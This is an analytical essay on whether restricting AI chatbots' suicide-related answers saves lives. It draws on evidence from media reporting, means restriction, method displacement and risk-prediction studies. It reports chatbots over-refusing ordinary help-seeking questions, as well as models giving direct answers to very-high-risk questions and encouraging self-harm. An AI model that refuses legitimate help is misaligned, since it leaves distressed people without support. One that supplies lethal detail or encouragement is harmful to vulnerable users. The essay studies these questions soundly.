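The guidelines rest largely on studies of imitation. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled 14 studies of celebrity suicides and found that total suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after the news (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When reports gave the celebrity's method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%) in 11 studies. General reporting of suicide made no measurable difference. The 13% rise may have occurred because people identified with the celebrity, which would make it a poor guide to the effect of a chatbot's answer. The rise in deaths by the reported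 method is more relevant, although imitation could explain that too.

Tests of restricting the coverage have weaker designs. Suicide rates among young women fell while Detroit went without newspapers for more than nine months, according to the review *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*. In Vienna, a suicide prevention association gave journalists guidelines in mid-1987, after sensational coverage of deaths on the city's underground. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck report in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* that suicides and attempts on the underground fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year and then stayed fairly low. This sustained drop is impressive, but it concerns one transport system, and the campaign began when the problem was conspicuous, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

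Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr tried a more careful test in Germany in *News for life* (2023). They offered online training to 63 newsrooms, 22 of which took part, and coded 4,015 articles from before and after. Across the German press, the number of articles that gave a method or location dropped by about half after each of two rounds of training. However, the newsrooms that took the training showed no clear improvement over those that declined it, except for fewer days with a burst of such articles.

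Arendt and colleagues then compared suicides in the five states where participating local newspapers were based with those in the other eleven. They estimated that the training had prevented 17 suicides in a year, but urged caution about the figure. In a second, simpler analysis, the gap between the two groups of states widened by 32 suicides a month, a rate more than twenty times the first estimate. Because the two results differ so much, the study doesn't show how many lives the training saved, if any.

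### Stories about coping

Information about suicide can also protect people. In Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, Papageno is about to kill himself when three boys remind him of another way to solve his problem. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) named the protective influence of such stories the Papageno effect in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*.

That study examined 497 articles published in 11 Austrian newspapers over six months of 2005. For each article, it compared the suicide rate in the newspaper's circulation area during the week after publication with the rate about two weeks earlier. Rates tended to fall after articles about people who had thought of suicide but coped in another way. The correlation was −0.11, so these articles account for only about 1% of the variation. The study also used regional totals, so it is unknown whether the people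 who did not die had read the articles.

Two of its other findings are awkward for chatbot developers. Articles with step-by-step descriptions of a method, about a fifth of the sample, did not precede a significant rise in suicides. Perhaps they described methods that readers already knew, as the Taiwanese results would suggest. Articles that gave contact details for a support service preceded a slight rise (a correlation of 0.10) that was no longer significant after adjustment for other features of the coverage. This finding does not suggest that a helpline number alone helps, but it does not show that numbers do harm either, since newspapers may have printed them beside the most alarming stories.

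A more recent experiment avoids the problem of regional totals. Participants who saw influencers' posts about hope and recovery had fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards and became more willing to seek help (*Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025)). The effect on suicidal thoughts was larger in those who had more to begin with. The participants were a convenience sample of the general population, and the experiment measured thoughts and intentions rather than deaths. Still, the result favours a default that does more than refuse. A chatbot that answers Tom's remark about his sister by describing how other people have got through such a week is doing roughly what those posts did.

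### The chatbot as a protection

Gas was useful for cooking and pesticides for protecting crops, but neither could talk someone out of suicide, as a chatbot might. Restricting chatbots could therefore cause deaths as well as prevent them, which is a serious difficulty for the analogy.

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, an opinion piece for the news site Transformer, Miers and Yeh argue that legal liability will push developers towards blunt responses, such as offering a crisis line at the first mention of distress or ending the conversation. These responses, they argue, could deepen someone's shame or stop them from saying more. As evidence that chatbots can help, they cite a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 30 people said that it had helped them avoid suicide. They also cite a survey of people aged 12 to 21 in which 13%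 had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those had found it helpful.

The 30 Replika users deserve to be taken seriously, but their answers cannot show that the chatbot prevented 30 deaths. At an average suicide rate of ten per 100,000 a year, one suicide would be expected among 1,000 people over ten years. Even if all 30 users had seventy times the average risk, roughly that of people who recently survived an attempt, only about one would be expected to die by suicide within five years. Most of them would therefore probably have survived without Replika. They describe relief during a bad time, which is valuable in itself. The survey also could not include anyone who had died, and it may have missed people who stopped using Replika because they found it harmful.

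A developer can restrict a chatbot's harmful behaviour and still let people talk to it. Similarly, the British gas industry removed carbon monoxide from the domestic supply, and people kept using their cookers. A chatbot that refuses to describe suicide methods can still ask a user about their day. None of the benefits that Replika's users reported obviously required it to provide information about methods or encourage suicide.

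Models often restrict too much, as Ash did with questions about where to find help. Miers and Yeh's worry about blunt responses is therefore reasonable, though it is more a reason for better defaults than for no defaults.

The reply is much weaker when the chatbot serves as a confidant. The warmth and constant availability that comforted some Replika users may also draw others away from their families. Household gas could still provide heat without carbon monoxide, but nobody has shown that a chatbot can provide comfort without fostering dependence.

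### When the historical result should carry over

Gas and pesticide restrictions worked where people would otherwise have used the restricted product, where the restriction did not rely on their cooperation, and where they kept the product's ordinary benefits. For a chatbot, the second condition depends mostly on whether the model follows its own rules. The table applies all three conditions to each role.

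| Role | Would the person lack it without the chatbot? | Does the restriction hold in practice? | Can the benefit stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method information | Sometimes, and least often for well-known methods | Mostly, for the most dangerous questions | Yes |
| Help with planning | More often, because few sources answer questions about one person's situation | Only partly | Yes |
| Encouragement | Unclear | No, since lapses are still common | Yes, if the chatbot keeps talking |
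| Confidant | It depends on who else the person has | Yes, if software enforces the limits | Not reliably |

The historical record therefore reasonably supports withholding information about unfamiliar methods and refusing to help with plans. The case for stopping chatbots from encouraging self-harm does not depend on the analogy, because such encouragement has no benefit. Limits on companionship need separate trials that include a comparison group and measure whether users who lose the chatbot turn to other people.

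A chatbot fits the comparison best as a source of method information, but even then the effect of restricting it depends on what alternatives remain. Sri Lanka's pesticide bans worked partly because the products still on sale were less deadly. A chatbot's refusal does not change any other source of the same information.

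## Whether restricted users turn to other sources

Someone whose chatbot refuses to describe a method of suicide can look for the description elsewhere. Opponents of bridge barriers have long made the same objection, that a determined person will find another way. This could mean method substitution, in which the person uses a different method of suicide, or displacement, in which the person seeks the same method or information elsewhere, such as at another bridge or from another chatbot. A restriction can still save lives if everyone substitutes a less deadly method, but not if everyone moves to an equivalent bridge.

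### The arithmetic of switching

Suppose *N* people a year attempt suicide by a method with case fatality *f*₁, so *N* × *f*₁ of them die. A restriction then removes the method. A share *s* of these people turn to another method, with case fatality *f*₂, and the rest make no attempt. Now *s* × *N* × *f*₂ people die, and the number of deaths averted is:

*N*(*f*₁ − *s* × *f*₂)

If 1,000 people a year attempt suicide by a method that kills 30% of them, 300 die. If a restriction blocks that method, and 80% of them switch to one that kills 5% while the rest make no attempt, 40 die and the restriction prevents 260 deaths. If all of them switch, 50 die and the restriction still prevents 250 deaths.

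If the replacement is as deadly as the original, the restriction saves lives only among people who do not switch. If 80% switch, it saves 60 of the 300 people who would otherwise have died. If the replacement is deadlier, the restriction can increase deaths, but only when the share of people who switch is greater than the original's fatality rate divided by the replacement's. For a replacement that kills 60%, deaths increase if more than half of people switch. If 80% switched to it, 480 people would die instead of 300.

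The formula assumes that people who do not switch methods survive, although some will make an attempt later. It also assigns everyone who switches the average risk of the new method, although people who go to the trouble of switching may be more determined than average. Finally, it assumes that a restriction removes a method completely, which few do. If a restriction prevents only a quarter of attempts by that method, the benefit or harm is a quarter as large.

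### Other bridges

Bridges are a good test of displacement because the alternative is nearly identical and often close by. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) found 17 studies that counted suicides both at a site with a preventive measure and elsewhere. Most of the sites were bridges. The paper pooled 16 of the studies, leaving out one that tested only encouragement to seek help. The table gives the incidence rate ratios for restricting access without any other measure.

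| Suicides counted | Ratio after restriction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the restricted site | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| At nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72 to 1.38 |
| At other sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76 to 1.29 |
| At sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90 to 1.58 |
| By the same method, anywhere in the area | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| By other methods | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.22 |
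| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.14 |

Suicides at the restricted sites fell by 91%, and those at similar sites did not change. The 23% fall in suicides by the same method is the most useful figure because it includes deaths at other bridges. It would be close to zero if most people had gone to another bridge instead.

The ratio of 1.19 deserves attention despite its wide interval. Ten studies counted suicides at sites of a different or unspecified type, which totalled about 110 a year before the restrictions. A 19% rise would mean 21 more deaths a year, compared with about 60 fewer at the restricted sites in all 16 studies. The top of the interval would mean 64 more deaths a year, enough to cancel the benefit. However, Too and colleagues could not adjust for population growth, which would raise the ratio on its own.

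The figure for all suicides is of very little use here. In some of these places the restricted method accounted for only about 5% of suicides, so a 23% fall in it would lower the total by about 1%. An interval that runs from a 17% fall to a 14% rise is too wide to detect a change that small. The net effect is easier to see where a large share of deaths by one method occur at a single site. In the Australian state of Victoria, one bridge had accounted for about 40% of suicides by jumping. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* (Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues, 2023) found that the statewide rate of suicide by jumping fell after the bridge got a barrier.

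To explain why people might not just go to the next bridge, Too and colleagues suggest that they choose a well-known site because they have heard of other deaths there or because it means something to them, and may never think of the alternatives. Their earlier Australian research found that more than 70% of people who died at such sites lived over five kilometres away, so they had not simply used whatever was closest.

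Older reviews were less reassuring. A 2013 review by some of the same researchers pooled six studies and found 44% more suicides at other jumping sites after a barrier went up, although suicides by jumping still fell by 28% overall. Another review, which Steeg and colleagues rated as moderate in quality, pooled seven studies and reported "no significant increase" elsewhere. But its estimate was a 46% rise, with an interval from a 16% fall to a 154% rise, so it could not rule out a large shift to other sites. According to Too and colleagues, the 2013 result came mainly from one Toronto study, whose researchers later changed their minds.

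### The Toronto barrier

In 2003, Toronto finished a barrier on a bridge where about nine people a year had died by suicide. The first evaluation, based on four years of data after construction, suggested that the barrier had failed. Suicides at the bridge fell from 9.3 a year to none, but those at the city's other bridges rose from 8.7 to 14.2. Suicides by jumping across the city hardly changed, going from 56.4 a year to 56.6 (Medical Xpress' *Suicide barriers may fail to cut suicide rates as people go elsewhere* (2010)). In the formula, *f*₂ equalled *f*₁ and *s* was about 1. Anthony Levitt, one of the investigators, concluded that barriers alone "are not sufficient" to deter people who intend to die this way (Sunnybrook's *Physical barriers on bridges may not decrease overall suicide rates* (2010)).

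Levitt's team later repeated the analysis with more data. *Did the suicide barrier work after all?* (Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues, 2017) compared the 11 years before the barrier with the 11 years after, adjusting for population growth. Suicides at the bridge had fallen from 9.0 a year to 0.1. Suicides at other bridges had almost returned to their earlier level, at 10.0 a year compared with 9.6 before the barrier. Deaths at the most similar bridge nearby rose during construction and for two years afterwards, then declined.

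Sinyor and colleagues think that publicity caused the temporary rise. Between 1998 and 2003 the main newspapers and magazines ran 207 articles about the bridge and suicide, nearly half of which mentioned the barrier's cost. Each article about suicide at the bridge was associated with about 1% more suicides from bridges in the following year, but also with slightly fewer from buildings. The coverage may therefore have affected where people died more than how many did. The team also suggests that sceptical articles did particular harm, but it found no significant association between articles with negative views of the barrier and later deaths.

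The longer study still does not settle how many lives the barrier saved. Across the city, suicides by jumping fell by 10%, from 57.0 to 51.3 a year, which could be due to chance. Suicides by all other methods fell by 16% over the same period. Suicides from buildings rose from 38.1 to 41.2 a year. If they had also fallen by 16%, there would have been about 32 a year, nine fewer than there were, which is the same as the number of deaths the barrier prevented at the bridge each year. Some people may have gone to buildings instead, or the city may have had more tall buildings, and the totals don't show which.

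A third study, published in 2024, modelled the trend from 1998 to 2020. According to a summary by the psychiatrist David Gratzer (*From the Editor*), suicides from all of Toronto's bridges fell by 49% immediately after the barrier and did not rebound. The researchers estimated that the barrier had saved 150 lives over 17 years, or about nine a year, which allows for almost no switching. They found no significant change in suicides by other methods, with a ratio of 1.04, or a 4% increase. But Toronto had about 214 suicides a year away from its bridges, and 4% of those is eight or nine deaths. An increase of that size could cancel the whole benefit and still be lost in the ordinary variation from year to year.

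There is therefore strong evidence that people did not permanently move to other bridges. It is less certain that they did not turn to other methods, because the only evidence is the lack of any clear sign that they did.

### Other methods after the change of gas supply

The best-known evidence for substitution comes from the countries that removed carbon monoxide from household gas. Lim and colleagues could calculate how suicides by other methods changed afterwards in 13 of them, counting England and Wales separately. These suicides rose by between 25% and 66% in eight, fell in Switzerland and Denmark, and showed no clear change in the other three.

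Deaths by other methods can rise for reasons other than substitution. People who would have used gas can account for no more of that rise than the fall in gas deaths. The table compares the fall in gas deaths with the rise in deaths by other methods, using rates per 100,000 people from the studies that Lim and colleagues collected.

| Place | Fall in gas suicides | Rise in other suicides | Rise divided by fall |
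|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 8.65 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| Scotland | 4.00 | 3.06 | 0.8 |
| West Germany | 2.17 | 4.47 | 2.1 |
| Netherlands | 1.36 | 3.42 | 2.5 |
| Australia | 0.78 | 2.45 | 3.1 |
| Japan | 0.47 | 3.43 | 7.3 |
| Belgium | 0.61 | 5.93 | 9.7 |

In five of the seven rows, other suicides rose by at least twice as much as gas suicides fell. Even if everyone who would have used gas had died another way, most of the rise would have had some other cause. Scotland is the worrying case because substitution could explain the whole increase there. If so, it would have cancelled about three quarters of the benefit. In England and Wales, where gas had been most important, substitution would have cancelled less than a tenth by the same reasoning. That figure depends on the study, though. Another study, comparing different years, found that other suicides there rose by 28% instead of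 5%.

Lim and colleagues conclude that the increases were coincidental. They point out that the increases were concentrated between 1960 and 1975, when more people had access to cars and to medicines that were dangerous in overdose. After later restrictions on pesticides and medicines, suicides by other methods mostly fell or stayed level. This is their best argument, because if removing one method drove people to others, it should have done so in later decades too.

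Their statistical test is less convincing. They plotted 29 restrictions of all kinds and found almost no relationship between the change in the restricted method and the change in other methods. The slope was −0.06, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.14, and they say that complete substitution would give −1. But they used the change in other methods to predict the change in the restricted one. Other methods rose and fell for many unrelated reasons, and their changes were spread more than twice as widely, which adds noise to the predictor and flattens the line. A rough calculation from the reported spreads suggests that complete substitution would give a slope of only about −0.16, which is inside the interval, so the test cannot rule out even complete substitution.

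Sri Lanka's later pesticide bans give a better idea of how much of the benefit a country might lose to deaths by other methods. In 2015, pesticide suicides were about 4.4 per 100,000 below the level that Knipe and colleagues predicted from the earlier trend, and total suicides were about 2.3 per 100,000 below it. If the predictions were right, deaths by other methods offset nearly half of the reduction in pesticide suicides.

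### Where chatbot users can go

A person whose chatbot refuses a request can open a rival product, a search engine or a forum within seconds, while the crisis is still at its worst, whereas someone stopped by a bridge barrier has to travel to reach another bridge. Some people can also run an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download. Safety improvements the developer makes later don't change the copies people have already downloaded.

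New alternatives can also appear in response to a restriction, which doesn't happen with bridges. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that dozens of small do-it-yourself chatbot platforms have launched since the larger companies came under pressure to tighten their safeguards. As the popular platforms became stricter, users they had banned looked for less restricted ones. These can also be worse for users' privacy. The developer of one such app told the Bureau that people sent it very sensitive data, which the developer still needed to encrypt.

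The Bureau does not say how many people moved, or whether any of them were suicidal. No published study appears to have tracked how many chatbot users went elsewhere after a restriction, or what happened to them. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s would have been a good opportunity for such a study. The change had a known deadline and applied to one age group on one platform, so researchers could have compared those users with slightly older ones.

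Age limits do not keep children away from chatbots. The most popular ones officially require users to be 13, but in a survey of 1,211 young Americans, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026). Some of them may have used products meant for their age, and the survey does not show whether any had switched from one product to another. Still, a teenager who lost access to one companion in 2025 could probably have found another without much trouble.

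### The same models outside their apps

Many of the alternatives run on the same few models. Software companies build these models into their own products through a developer interface (API), which gives access to the model without the consumer app around it. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection is lost without the app.

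They put the 30 questions from McBain and colleagues to five newer models: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. In March 2026 they asked each model every question 100 times through its public website and 100 times through a developer interface, which produced 30,000 responses. Another language model classified each answer as direct or not, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers on 96% of a sample.

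The models answered very-high-risk questions directly 24.8% of the time through the developer interface and 4.6% of the time through the consumer product. For high-risk questions, the rates were 80.1% and 48.4%. Direct answers to these two groups of questions included a referral to a crisis service or professional less often through the developer interface (64%) than through the consumer product (74%). Gemini was an exception to the overall pattern, answering directly slightly more often through its consumer product.

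The greater danger is that people in a crisis will use somebody else's app without knowing which safeguards it lacks, since very few will write their own software to reach a model. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who tells a video game character about suicidal thoughts, a conversation the game's developer never planned for. They ran the models without added instructions, so their results are close to a worst case, and most finished apps probably fall between the two figures. Some apps, however, add very little. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a test of commercial chatbot apps in which 48% never directed a suicidal user to emergency services.

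The consumer products gave direct answers to 72% of questions from people seeking help or advice, compared with 91% through the developer interface. Their extra caution kept dangerous details from users, but it also kept some useful advice from them. A person who asks for help and gets a deflection has a reason to try another source.

### When the alternative is worse

The formula for physical methods needs a small change before it fits chatbots, because a person who gets no answer anywhere is still suicidal. Suppose *N* people ask a chatbot for something harmful. Their risk of dying is *p*₁ if the chatbot supplies it, *p*₂ if they get something similar elsewhere, and *p*₀ if they never get it. If a share *s* of them go elsewhere, a refusal averts this many deaths:

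*N*(*p*₁ − *s* × *p*₂ − (1 − *s*) × *p*₀)

Nobody knows these risks, but invented numbers can show how the effect of refusing depends on how many people go elsewhere and how harmful the other source is. Suppose 10,000 people ask, and their risk of death is 1.2% with the chatbot's answer and 1% without any. If the chatbot answers, 120 die. If it refuses and nobody looks further, 100 die. If half go to a source as harmful as the chatbot, 110 die, so refusing still averts ten deaths. If that source instead raises their risk to 1.6%, 130 die, ten more than if the chatbot had answered. At that higher risk, refusing reduces deaths only if fewer than a third of the people go elsewhere.

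When a chatbot withholds information about a method, the source a user turns to instead may well be less harmful. A search engine can return a page about the method, but it gives less help with planning than a chatbot can. If help with planning makes a chatbot's answer dangerous, refusing to provide that help would save lives even if every user then turned to a search engine. A forum where other users encourage suicide could be much worse than either a chatbot or a search engine.

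The risk of driving people towards something worse is greatest for emotional support, because chatbots differ so much in how they treat people in distress. In tests by Liao and colleagues, the safest product had five or more harmful behaviours in 10% of conversations, and the Character.AI personas in at least 85%. If a stricter rule halved the safest product's rate to 5% but annoyed one user in 16 into switching to a persona with a rate of 85%, the average across the original users would be back at 10%.

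The same calculation is far more favourable to restricting the worst products. Somebody who leaves a chatbot that behaves badly in 85% of conversations can hardly find a more harmful one and will probably find a better one. Displacement is therefore a reason to tighten restrictions on the least safe products first, and to be careful about restrictions that make the safest ones unpleasant to use. Withholding method details is unlikely to drive users away, since most would never notice. The risk is much greater when a companion loses its memory or personality, because these are what people came for.

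### Friction and common standards

People may not switch to another method even when switching is easy. After a barrier went up on one Toronto bridge, suicides did not rise in the long run at several other bridges within five kilometres' walk. Britain's limits on medicine pack sizes added only a small inconvenience, yet fewer people died of overdoses of the restricted painkiller.

It is uncertain how far the evidence from bridges applies to chatbots. People who travelled to a particular bridge seem to have been attached to that place, and someone who confides in a particular character may be attached to it in the same way. Someone who wants a fact has no such attachment and can get it from any source. Friction should therefore be less effective at stopping people from seeking information elsewhere than from seeking a new confidant, although they would miss a lost confidant more.

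Unlike a physical barrier, a chatbot can influence how many people leave for other sources. If it refuses to give method details but keeps talking, the person has some reason to stay, and the crisis may pass during the conversation. If it gives a helpline number and ends the chat, the person is left alone and can turn to a search engine within seconds. Developers could test this by comparing how often users abandon the conversation after each kind of refusal, though they would not see where those users went.

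The other way to limit displacement is to make the alternatives safer, as Sri Lanka did by removing a whole class of pesticides. Partial measures have had mixed results on bridges. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide*, studied four bridges with structures that made jumping harder but still possible. Suicides fell at two and did not detectably change at the other two.

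A standard that covered every large chatbot would remove the most convenient alternatives. State laws on companion chatbots are a step towards one because they bind competing operators equally. These laws do not cover search engines, most forums or models that people run on their own computers, but under the formula, a standard still helps if it lowers either the share of restricted users who find an alternative or the harm that the alternative does.

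The results from developer interfaces are a reason to train refusals into the model rather than rely on filters in the consumer app. Cantor and colleagues want companies to disclose which protections are built into the model and which are only in the product, so other developers know what they have to add. They note that Anthropic and xAI publish the standing instructions for their consumer chatbots, and OpenAI and Meta do not.

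Displacement is also a problem for vulnerable-user screening, and probably a bigger one than for means restriction. People who would hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot that flags its users could also take those thoughts to another chatbot, because they want a listener and every rival offers one. The first company can then no longer detect that they are in danger, however accurate its screening is.

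## How accurately at-risk users can be identified

Claims about software that detects suicide risk often fail to distinguish recognition from prediction. Recognition means judging whether a message or conversation expresses suicidal thoughts, while prediction means judging whether a person will later attempt suicide or die by it. A clinician can check recognition by reading the conversation, but checking a prediction requires waiting weeks or months to see what happens. Most people who express suicidal thoughts never act on them.

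Recognising signs of suicidal thinking in a user's message is a different task from placing their account in a higher-risk group, which is a prediction about the person. Software can be good at one and poor at the other, so an accuracy figure means little until the company explains which task it measured.

### From accuracy to predictive value

Researchers describe both kinds of test by their sensitivity (the share of true cases the test flags) and specificity (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged). To judge how far to trust a flag, a company also needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people or conversations that are true cases. This value depends heavily on the base rate, or how common true cases are in the group.

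Suppose a test covers *N* people, a share *b* of whom are true cases. If its sensitivity is *se* and its specificity is *sp*, it correctly flags *N* × *b* × *se* people and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *sp*). The *N* cancels, and Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value as:

*b* × *se* / (*b* × *se* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *sp*))

Even if a test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the share of its flags that are correct depends on how many of the people screened are suicidal. In a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients are suicidal, a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 180 of the suicidal patients and 40 others, so 82% of its flags are correct. Among 100,000 people of whom 100 are suicidal, the same test flags 90 of the suicidal people and 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

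The positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), is a quick way to compare tests. For this test it is 18. Multiplying the pre-test odds that someone is a case by this ratio gives the odds after the test flags them. When cases are very rare, the predictive value is therefore roughly the base rate times the ratio.

### Predicting who will act

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from medical records. The studies covered 35 million records. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, depending on the outcome and study design.

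The 82% comes from case-control studies, in which researchers start with people known to have harmed themselves and choose others to compare them with. That design tends to exaggerate accuracy. In cohort studies, which follow everyone in a group, sensitivity was only 45% or 46%. The algorithms had classed as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died.

The pooled likelihood ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9. Spittal and colleagues calculated what an algorithm with a slightly better ratio of 10 would achieve in different groups over a year, and did the same for a ratio of 50, which is far above the pooled results.

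| Outcome and group | Base rate | Predictive value at a ratio of 10 | Predictive value at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

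The users of a general-purpose chatbot are much closer to the first row than to the last. If 80,000 of 800 million users die by suicide each year, an algorithm with 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 36,000 of them and 40 million other users, so about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

Even the better rows overstate how accurately a company could identify who is in danger this week, because fewer people harm themselves in a week than in a year. About 6.5% of people who leave a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. At that lower base rate, an algorithm with a ratio of 20 would be right about 30% of the people it flags, instead of 58%.

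Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should get treatment. They also found the research weak, judging only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

One result in their review is more encouraging for screening. Among patients who had visited a mental health specialist, the 5% with the highest risk scores accounted for 48% of suicides in the next 90 days. That implies a risk about 17 times that of the other patients, which is close to the level at which, by Rose's arithmetic, a small high-risk group accounts for half of all deaths. Screening can therefore identify a group with a disproportionate share of deaths, even though nearly everyone in the group survives. But these were psychiatric patients with detailed medical records, and no published study has shown that chatbot conversations can be used to identify high-risk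 users as accurately.

Beezhold, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture*, give a more basic reason for the poor results. Most people who will die by suicide have not yet decided to when they are assessed, so neither a clinician nor an algorithm can detect the decision. About three quarters of people who die by suicide in the United Kingdom are also not under the care of mental health services at the time, so no specialist is assessing them. A chatbot has a possible advantage because someone may be typing to it when the decision begins to form. To use that advantage, it has to recognise the danger in what the person is writing at the time, which a forecast of their risk over a year does little to help with.

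### Official guidance and its critics

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, instructs clinicians: "Do not use risk assessment tools and scales to predict future suicide". Clinicians should also not use them to decide who gets treatment or who can go home, and should not sort patients into low, medium and high risk for any of these purposes. Instead, they should ask what each patient needs. In 2025, NHS England recommended this approach to all mental health practitioners, including those whose patients have never harmed themselves.

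NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) had little direct evidence to draw on. It included only two studies, and neither compared patients who had a risk assessment with patients who did not. The studies compared assessments by different professionals, such as nurses and psychiatrists, and mostly found no difference in how well those assessments identified people who harmed themselves again. The committee relied mainly on its members' experience, and decided against recommending further research because it thought new evidence was unlikely to change practice.

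In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) argue that such definite advice needed better support, and that NHS England should not have extended it to other patients without a new review. They accept the committee's worry that hospitals might use a low score to deny someone care, but point out that nobody has tested whether this happens more often with a tool than without one.

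These are fair criticisms of how NICE reached its conclusion, but they do not show that the conclusion was wrong. Research that NICE left out also supports it. According to the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used*, most scales for patients who had harmed themselves predicted no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings of risk, and some did considerably worse.

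For chatbots, the guidance applies most clearly to any plan that gives some users less protection because they scored low. It applies less to a system that keeps the same safe defaults for everyone and uses a score only to offer some users more protection.

### The case for probabilities

*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) argues that critics judge these models by the wrong measures. A good model can give each person a probability, as doctors' calculators for heart disease do, and does not need to sort people into high and low risk. Those probabilities should be judged by their calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 2% of the people it gives a 2% risk will die.

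Predictive value also depends on the threshold for flagging someone, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that the right threshold depends on what happens to the people above it. They cite an economic analysis of American primary care in which a safety plan and follow-up calls would be cost-effective even if only 0.07% of flagged patients went on to die by suicide. That is below the 0.1% in the first row of the table. A predictive value that looks absurdly low can therefore be good enough if the response is cheap, helpful and harmless, but it is a large assumption that a response will be all three.

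Screening depends on prediction models that stay accurate for new patients, and few have been shown to do so. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found 167 models, only 14 of which had been tested on people outside the data used to build them. It judged that five predicted well in such tests, including the Oxford Mental Illness and Suicide tool (OxMIS).

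OxMIS estimates the risk of suicide within a year for people with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorders. It uses 17 items, including age, sex, previous self-harm, recent medication and whether a parent died by suicide. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness*, built it from Swedish records and then tested it on 16,387 patients from other regions of the country. At a 1% threshold, it classified 4,182 of them as high risk, including 77 of the 139 (55%) who died by suicide within the year.

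The tool classified a quarter of the patients as high-risk, and this group included slightly more than half of those who died by suicide. About 2% of the high-risk group died by suicide, against 0.5% of the other patients. Because of this low predictive value, Fazel and colleagues left risk categories out of the online calculator, which gives only a probability.

OxMIS performed about as well in Finland. *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland* (Sariaslan, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2023) reported a sensitivity of 59% and a predictive value of 2.1% at the same threshold. The predicted probabilities matched actual suicide rates very closely up to about 5%, but were too high for the 1.3% of patients with higher scores.

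OxSATS, a related tool also built in Sweden, performed less well when applied elsewhere. It estimates the risk of suicide in the year after someone goes to hospital for self-harm. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model*, applied it to 16,130 patients in Oxford, 106 of whom died by suicide. It ranked patients fairly well, giving a patient who died a higher score than one who did not about 73% of the time. But it predicted roughly 75% more deaths than occurred, partly because suicide after self-harm was rarer in Oxford than in Sweden. The totals matched after the researchers adjusted the formula, as expected, because they had fitted the adjustment to the same patients.

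Fazel helped to develop both tools and co-wrote all three of these studies, so tests by other teams would be valuable. Nobody has yet shown that using such a model prevents suicides. A randomised trial of one was still under way in the United States in early 2026.

A chatbot company would find it hard to copy this work. OxMIS relies on hospital, prescription and family records that a chatbot does not have. More importantly, the researchers could correct OxSATS only because they knew which patients had died. A chatbot company seldom learns what happened to its users, so it cannot check whether a predicted risk of 2% is accurate.

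### An audit of real conversations

Recognition is more promising because the evidence is in the text and the base rate is higher. The best data from real users come from Stamatis and colleagues, who audited 20,000 conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or non-suicidal self-injury.

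The judge flagged 800 conversations. Ash's safety classifier, which runs separately from the chatbot and triggers a crisis banner, had already flagged 456 of them. Psychologists reviewed the rest and confirmed signs of risk in 80 that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had provided crisis resources in 77 of those 80. The other three all concerned self-injury without suicidal intent.

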